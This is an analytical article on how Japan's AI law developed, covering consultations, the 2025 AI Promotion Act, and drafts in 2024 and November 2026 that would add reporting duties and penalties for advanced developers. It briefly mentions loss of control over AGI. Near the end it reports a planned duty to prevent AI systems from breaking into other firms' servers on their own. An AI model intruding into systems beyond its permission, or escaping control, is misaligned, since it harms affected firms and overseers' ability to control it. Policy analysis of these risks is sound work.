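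The national association of consumer advisers, whose members handle consumer complaints, was more moderate. It asked the government to analyse the specific risks consumers face, decide on rules according to how severe those risks are, and act quickly against false information. It also asked that the same rules apply to Japanese and foreign companies.

The panel's main reply was that existing law already covered many of these harms. Its interim report cited three criminal cases: face-swapped pornography of celebrities, a computer virus written with generative AI, and a fraud that used an AI-generated woman. Prosecutors had dealt with them under laws on defamation, copyright, computer viruses and fraud. The panel also listed 14 kinds of risk and named relevant laws for all but one, the loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks as well as a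 person. The white paper had suggested studying binding law for false information about election candidates, but the panel listed existing laws for that risk too, including defamation law, the election law and a law on online platforms.

The criminal cases are good evidence that judges can punish people who misuse AI. The list of laws is less convincing, because a law can be relevant without providing a remedy. After a public comment, the panel added the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures as a law relevant to the danger that a person might become absorbed in conversations with an AI and commit suicide. That act organises prevention policy and gives chatbot companies no specific duties. Defamation law applies to the person who makes or spreads a fake, but usually not to the developer whose tool produced it. The individuals who asked for output limits wanted rules that bind the developer.

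JEITA, the electronics industry association, agreed that the government should start from existing law. If Japan did legislate, it argued, the new law should concentrate on the risks in the draft that no statute covered, namely loss of control over AGI and harmful relationships between people and AI. Most individual commenters, by contrast, were worried about harms that had already occurred.

The Japan News, the Yomiuri Shimbun's English-language newspaper, also found the government's response too weak. Its 11 March opinion article, *AI Bill* (2025), described the bill as a shift away from the government's earlier caution about legislation, but said it still put development first. The article suggested that the government and the parties consider revising the bill to make it more effective.

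### Innovation, penalties and foreign companies

One argument against penalties is that, according to the panel, Japanese companies are so careful to obey the law that a new rule may lead them to abandon research or services the rule would have allowed. Another is that legislators need time to define an offence precisely, and the technology may have changed by then. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business federation with many internet companies among its members, accepted a minimum of hard law but argued that penalties could discourage research and that legal duties without penalties could make the rules effective.

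JANE also argued that new rules on credit assessment would be unnecessary duplication. The EU treats AI that assesses creditworthiness as high-risk, but Japan already regulates lenders through its laws on moneylending and instalment sales, so JANE wanted the new law to exclude that field. This argument is strong where a regulator already supervises the company, but weaker for general-purpose chatbots and image generators, which have no such regulator.

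JEITA questioned the panel's premise, since foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan and the habits of Japanese firms are a poor guide to how those companies will behave. SoftBank warned that some foreign companies might weigh the risk of a penalty against the profit and move into grey areas, which could drive Japanese developers out of the market. It asked for consistent regulation at home and abroad. Fujitsu, JANE, NAFCA and the consumer advisers also wanted foreign companies to be covered, so creators and industry agreed on this point.

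The panel accepted the argument and suggested contacting foreign companies through their Japanese branches or representatives. But even if the rules treat all companies equally on paper, a purely voluntary system puts the most pressure on companies that depend on a Japanese ministry's goodwill, and most of those are Japanese. SoftBank's concern about unfair competition therefore partly supports sanctions that work abroad, although business groups more often cited foreign competition to argue for light rules.

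Some companies supported specific duties. NTT Data thought it would be effective to require developers to give certain information to the firms that build services on their models, but not to require those firms to inform their users. Workday, which sells HR software, supported regulation based on impact assessments, in which a company examines a high-risk system for problems such as discrimination. Microsoft praised Japan's soft-law approach and wanted any duty to report accidents to cover only confirmed ones, not near misses.

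An employee of the electronics company NEC represented Keidanren, Japan's largest business federation, on the panel. The minutes, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), do not name the members who spoke. One member, speaking for the business world, supported the report as a good balance between innovation and risk and hoped that Japan would lead global rulemaking. Another answered the innovation argument by saying that the state's duty to protect life, property and rights can sometimes outweigh short-term innovation.

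Taira, the former chair of the white paper's project team, told the same meeting that Japan would still aim to become the world's most AI-friendly country. The secretariat said the revisions made after the consultation had not changed the report's substance, and the members approved the report without objection.

In April 2026 the LDP's own AI panel urged the government to study penalties, according to the Miami Herald. In comments of 23 June on the government's draft AI plan, JANE still wanted companies to regulate themselves under guidelines, with no pressure to reveal trade secrets or details of the training process. But it now asked for reduced liability in return for following the guidelines, arguing that companies would otherwise have no incentive to obey soft law. This weakens the claim that Japanese companies will follow guidelines anyway. Reduced liability would also shift some of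 the cost of accidents to the victims, unless the guidelines were strict enough to prevent more accidents or another party paid.

### What the Diet asked the government to study

The main opposition parties supported the AI bill despite its lack of penalties. The Constitutional Democratic Party, the Japan Innovation Party and the Democratic Party for the People voted with the governing LDP and Komeito when the upper house passed it on 28 May 2025, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). The Communist Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, had voted against the bill in a lower house committee on 18 April. In that debate, the Communist member Shiokawa Tetsuya called for a ban on military uses of AI, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025). Fines for developers would not have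 resolved this objection, which differed from those of the artists and consumer advocates.

The committees in both houses attached supplementary resolutions, which state what members expect of the government but are not legally binding. The lower house committee adopted 15 points. It asked the government not to demand excessive information from companies, but also to study effective measures against companies that ignore official guidance on matters of serious risk. It also asked the government to consider proportionate regulation if new risks appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle, and to study responses to violations of intellectual property and publicity rights, including legislation if necessary.

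On 27 May the upper house committee adopted 20 points, some of them stronger. It added foreign companies to the passage on firms that ignore guidance and left out the limit to serious risks. It told the government to take particular care to protect intellectual property rights holders properly. It also wanted filing criminal complaints to be less of a burden for victims of deepfake pornography. On employment, it asked for an analysis of AI's effects and warned against using greater efficiency as an easy reason to cut staff.

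Members who voted for a law without penalties also asked the government to consider how to deal with companies that would not cooperate, and they reopened the question of copyright legislation. Like the white paper, they asked for studies of binding measures and set no deadline.

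## How penalties were drafted, dropped and revived, 2024 to 2026

Lawyers close to the LDP drafted binding measures in February 2024, fifteen months before the Diet asked the government to study them. Their draft would have let the state give orders to the largest AI developers and punish those that disobeyed. The government left that power out of the AI Promotion Act in 2025. In November 2026 a government working group proposed adding a narrower version.

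### The 2024 draft act

Five volunteers from the project team's working group wrote the draft, a set of slides outlining a "Basic Act for Promoting Responsible AI". Three of them, Okada Atsushi, Tonomura Keiji and Koyano Masaharu, had worked on the 2023 white paper. The other two were Ikegai Naoto, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, and another lawyer.

The volunteers argued that the EU, the United States and China were all moving towards binding law for the most capable models, and described two ways Japan could suffer if it alone did not. In Scenario A, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a service in Japan based on its own model. The Japanese government knows nothing about the model's design, training data or security, so it cannot assess the risk. In Scenario B, the model belongs to a large American company that normally shares some information voluntarily.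 When something goes wrong, the company deals first with the American and European authorities, which have legal powers over it. Japan gets less information, and gets it later, and the damage may spread in the meantime.

This argument was already weak where it concerned the United States. As the slides acknowledge, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound only federal agencies, and a rule requiring some cloud companies to report on foreign customers was still a proposal.

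The draft act would have worked as follows:

1. The government designates developers whose foundation models exceed a certain size and serve certain purposes.
2. Each designated developer sets up seven kinds of safeguard.
3. The developer reports regularly on these safeguards to the government or to a body such as AISI.
4. The government reviews the reports, publishes its assessment and can ask for corrections. If the developer neglects its duties or an incident occurs, officials can demand more information and inspect its premises.
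5. The state imposes fines or criminal penalties for breaches.

The volunteers took the seven duties from voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made to the US government. A developer would have to test high-risk systems with its own staff and outsiders, and share information about risks with the government and other companies. It would have to protect its unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. It would also have to tell users when they were dealing with generative AI, publish its models' abilities and limits, and support research on risks to society. The volunteers left out the eighth American commitment, to develop AI to help solve society's greatest problems.

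The law would state these duties only in general terms, and companies or industry associations would write the detailed standards. The EU's technical standards and an existing Japanese law on digital platforms work in a similar way. This makes the rules easier to update, but they depend on the standards being ready on time, and the EU's standards bodies missed their deadline.

The volunteers left many questions open, including how to measure a model's size, how far the law should reach abroad and how large the fines should be. They were also inconsistent about which breaches would carry penalties, a point that became important in 2026. One slide lists penalties for breaching the reporting duty or government orders, while the summary slide lists them for breaching "duties and orders". Under the second wording, the state could punish a developer for skipping a safety test even if no official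 had ordered one.

On 11 April 2024 BSA wrote that it supported the draft's aims and welcomed the role it gave the private sector. BSA was supporting the general model, and nobody had yet proposed an amount for the fines.

### "The world's most AI-friendly country"

On the same day, the project team published its second white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), whose subtitle set the goal of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. The party's summary recommended basing safety on voluntary action by companies, with soft law and "the minimum necessary hard law". The team expected safer systems to encourage more research and use, which would attract investment and produce better safety technology.

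The phrase "minimum necessary" could justify either the draft act, which would have covered only a few large developers, or a law with no penalties at all. At first the government seemed to be choosing the stricter reading. In May 2024 its AI strategy team wrote a paper on AI rules, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について*, with a separate part on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (February 2025), Habuka Hiroki counts both this paper and the February 2024 draft act as recommendations for new rules on large foundation models.

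### Why the government dropped penalties

On 20 January 2025 the news agency Jiji Press reported that the government would leave penalties out of its AI bill and planned to publish the names of malicious companies instead. ビジネスと人権リソースセンター's *日本:国会提出予定のAI法案、人権侵害などに関わったAI事業者名を公表できるようにする方針* (2025) reproduces the headline. Two weeks later, the panel's interim report recommended a central body to direct policy, a national plan, and guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process. It proposed that the state investigate risks and incidents with companies' voluntary cooperation. The panel had held seven meetings and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others.

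Habuka gives several reasons for the change. President Trump had repealed Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, and European leaders were worried that their own rules would hold back innovation. AI risks were complex, and nobody could yet assess the safety of advanced models well. The LDP had also lost its majority in the general election of October 2024, so an ambitious bill would have been hard to pass.

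The American reversal is the most convincing of these reasons, because the 2024 draft relied on the claim that Japan's partners were all adopting hard law. The limits of safety testing explain less. They are a good reason not to write a detailed safety standard into law, but a company can answer questions about an accident even if nobody can measure how safe its model is. The argument about the Diet is also less persuasive in hindsight, since the main opposition parties later supported the bill, though the government could not have been sure of their support when drafting it. Habuka was writing as an outside analyst, and the panel had its own arguments against penalties, such as the caution of Japanese companies.

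The panel also rejected regulating only large models and preferred to judge the actual risk. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a capable model that was small and cheap. The panel had drafted its report before then, but DeepSeek's model supported its doubts about using size to decide which models to regulate.

DeepSeek also made Scenario A less hypothetical, since China does not take part in the Hiroshima AI Process. On 6 February the Japanese government warned its ministries that DeepSeek stored data in China, where Chinese law applied, but it placed no specific restrictions on private users. Many Japanese technology companies welcomed the model and began offering their own versions, which they could adapt because DeepSeek had published the weights.

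### What the AI Promotion Act allows

Only one of the AI Promotion Act's 28 articles, Article 7, is in practice addressed to companies, according to the law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026). It requires businesses that use AI in their products or work to cooperate with national and local government policies. The Act does not mention foreign companies, but Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains that debates in the Diet made clear it should apply to them too.

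Under Article 16, officials collect information on how people develop and use AI and analyse cases in which improper purposes or methods have violated people's rights or interests. They can then offer guidance, advice and information or take "other necessary measures". A company that refuses to answer an inquiry breaks its duty to cooperate but faces no fine.

A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working as international and social conditions change, and to act if necessary. On 14 July 2026 the cabinet approved a second national AI plan that promised a "proactive and constant" review of the system, including the Act.

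Before the government submitted the bill, Habuka warned that if officials criticised companies for what they disclosed, cooperative companies would suffer while those that refused to answer escaped scrutiny. He recommended that the government use its inquiries to collect examples of good practice, and that it limit who could see sensitive answers. These measures would give willing companies less reason to withhold information, but they would not persuade a company that had already decided to say nothing.

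### From "the design of trust" to a working group

The LDP's subcommittee on AI and web3 published *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* on 19 May 2026. According to summary slides from April, the goal is to turn Japan into an "AI-driven nation", and the country must redesign its industries, public services and security because of AI agents, which pursue a goal instead of only answering questions. In one heading, the paper calls for a shift from "the strength of regulation" to "the design of trust".

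The heading probably means that the state should choose tools that would let people rely on a given system, rather than focus on whether to regulate more or less. Those tools could include a reporting duty with a penalty. The heading sounds like an argument for fewer rules, but in April the party's AI panel had also urged the government to study penalties. A developer cannot tell from the heading alone which duties to expect.

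Shiozaki Akihisa, who had been executive director of the 2023 project team, used similar language on 28 October 2026, when he opened the first meeting of a working group on AI law. He was by then state minister at the Cabinet Office, a post just below minister. He told the group that a "flat" debate over tightening or loosening regulation could no longer deal with the situation. His remarks appear in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), an article by a small news site that summarises Cabinet Office papers.

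Three of the group's seven members, Okada, Tonomura and Ikegai, were among the five volunteers behind the 2024 draft. All three had also belonged to the bodies that approved the interim report in February 2025, according to the minutes of the final meeting. They therefore drafted a law with penalties, accepted a report without them, and then helped bring them back. Their presence helps explain how the idea of penalties survived, but it does not explain why the government changed its mind twice.

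The government justified the second change mainly by saying that the risks had grown. Since the Diet passed the Act, officials had become more concerned that criminals could use AI for cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that AI systems could behave in unexpected ways. Officials also pointed out that the EU and American states such as California now imposed duties on developers.

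Members of the group were also dissatisfied with Article 16. One thought it worked in some areas but not others, and another suggested that some disclosure might now need legally binding rules. The article refers to cases in which someone's rights have already been harmed, so it was unclear whether officials could use it to demand a report when harm was only likely.

According to 日本時事新聞, the group's draft outline of 18 November stated that some companies had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16. This is the best evidence so far that voluntary cooperation has failed in Japan. It also counts against the view that companies treat official guidance as an order. But the outline did not identify the companies or the inquiries, or state whether the companies were Japanese or foreign. Its wording could refer to either a single dispute over trade secrets or a series of flat refusals.

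### What the companies told the group

On 11 November the group heard from six companies: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and the American firms Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office did not publish the presentations by Sakana AI and OpenAI. 日本時事新聞 describes three of the others.

Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts by developers "insufficient". It supported clear rules and government oversight only for developers of the most advanced models, and suggested incident reports and six-monthly risk reports as legal requirements. It also wanted a single evaluation and report to be valid in several countries, and proposed that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards the legal requirements.

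Google advised against a rigid approach and against duties that apply before a company releases a model. It wanted incident reports to fit existing procedures for cyber incidents and to cover only cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also asked for the same safety standards for every company, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it publishes its models' weights.

SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops Japanese language models, asked the government to collect only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. The company also warned that if the rules did not cover services run from abroad, the burden would fall on companies that take precautions in Japan. SoftBank had made a similar point in the earlier public consultation.

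None of the three objected to every legal duty, but each had commercial reasons for its position. A developer that already reports to regulators in Europe and California would spend little on a matching Japanese report. Google's narrower definition of an incident would reduce the number of reports it had to file. SB Intuitions competes in Japan with the American firms that the rules would cover.

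The draft outline met many of their requests, recommending consistency with foreign rules, protection for trade secrets and no duplicate paperwork. However, it would let the government gather information when serious harm was likely as well as after it had occurred, which went further than Google wanted.

### The November 2026 outline

The group divided AI by capability and by type of risk, and concluded that new binding law was needed mainly where highly capable systems created specific dangers. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else. The proposal therefore deals mostly with one of the three kinds of serious risk in the 2023 white paper, national security. It does little for the artists and deepfake victims who had asked for binding rules.

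On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, according to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a Jiji report in Tuoi Tre News. The bill would let the government recommend changes, issue orders and punish companies that disobeyed. Jiji thought the drafters had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

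Kyodo, another Japanese news agency, gave more detail in a report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The rules would cover companies that have a certain number of users in Japan and whose AI could cause a serious incident. Their systems would have to refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The companies would also have to prevent an AI system from breaking into another firm's servers on its own. People who only use AI would not face these penalties.

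Under the 18 November draft, officials would first recommend that a company improve poor safeguards, then order it to do so, and could impose a penalty only if it disobeyed the order. The draft called these penalties "indirect" because they punished the disobedience rather than the poor safeguards themselves. At the first meeting, members had raised the possibility of immediate penalties and emergency orders where public safety was at stake. The draft rejected direct penalties for developing or using AI, in line with its view that Japan should continue to promote both.

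This approach helps when nobody can define adequate safety in advance. A company does not have to guess whether a court will later find its safeguards too weak, because an official order specifies what to fix. But a company could neglect its safeguards until the government noticed, then avoid punishment by obeying the order.

The size of the penalties is uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to ¥100 million, about $628,000, and prison terms of up to a year. Neither Jiji nor Kyodo gives these figures, and the draft of 18 November left the amounts open. A maximum fine of ¥100 million would be far below the EU's and minor for a company the size of Google. The government also had not yet decided how capable a model must be to fall under the law. Some members doubted that computing power would remain a good test, because developers need less of it each year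 to build an equally capable model.

### If a foreign developer refuses to answer

Suppose criminals use a foreign company's model to shut down several Japanese hospitals. The government asks the company how its safeguards failed and whether other attackers are using the same method, but the company does not reply. The result depends on which of the three legal schemes applies.

| | 2024 draft act | AI Promotion Act | November 2026 proposal |
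|---|---|---|---|
| Is the company covered? | If the government has designated it; reach abroad undecided | Yes, according to debates in the Diet | If its AI is capable enough and has enough use in Japan |
| What must it report? | Its safeguards, at regular intervals | Nothing specific, only a general duty to cooperate | Serious incidents, and information the government demands |
| What can officials do next? | Demand reports, inspect premises, seek corrections | Investigate, advise and give guidance | Demand reports, recommend changes and issue orders |
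| What if it still refuses? | Fine or criminal penalty | No penalty | Penalty, amount undecided |

Under the 2024 draft, the government would already have received regular reports on the company's testing and security before the attack. Under the current Act, it would depend on public pressure and the company's goodwill. Japanese police could still pursue the criminals under existing law, but that would not oblige the company to explain anything.

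Under the 2026 proposal, a company's refusal to report would itself be an offence. The draft of 18 November penalises breaches of the reporting duty as well as breaches of orders, so officials could punish the refusal without first proving that the company's safeguards were inadequate. If they also wanted the company to change its model, they would have to follow the slower process of issuing a recommendation and then an order.

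This would work best in Scenario B. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have Japanese operations and customers to protect, so they would probably answer before the government had to punish them. A company with no staff or assets in Japan could ignore a fine, as in Scenario A, and neither Jiji nor Kyodo mentions a power to block its service. Kyodo had reported earlier in November that officials were still discussing how to protect Japanese users if the law covered foreign developers.

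Models with published weights are even harder to regulate. If a Japanese firm runs its own version of a Chinese model, the original developer may not be providing any service in Japan. The draft places the main duties on the upstream provider and calls for caution about imposing them on a firm that merely builds in a model whose safety the law already secures. That reason for leniency would not apply if the law could not reach the developer, so the government may have to seek answers from the Japanese firm.
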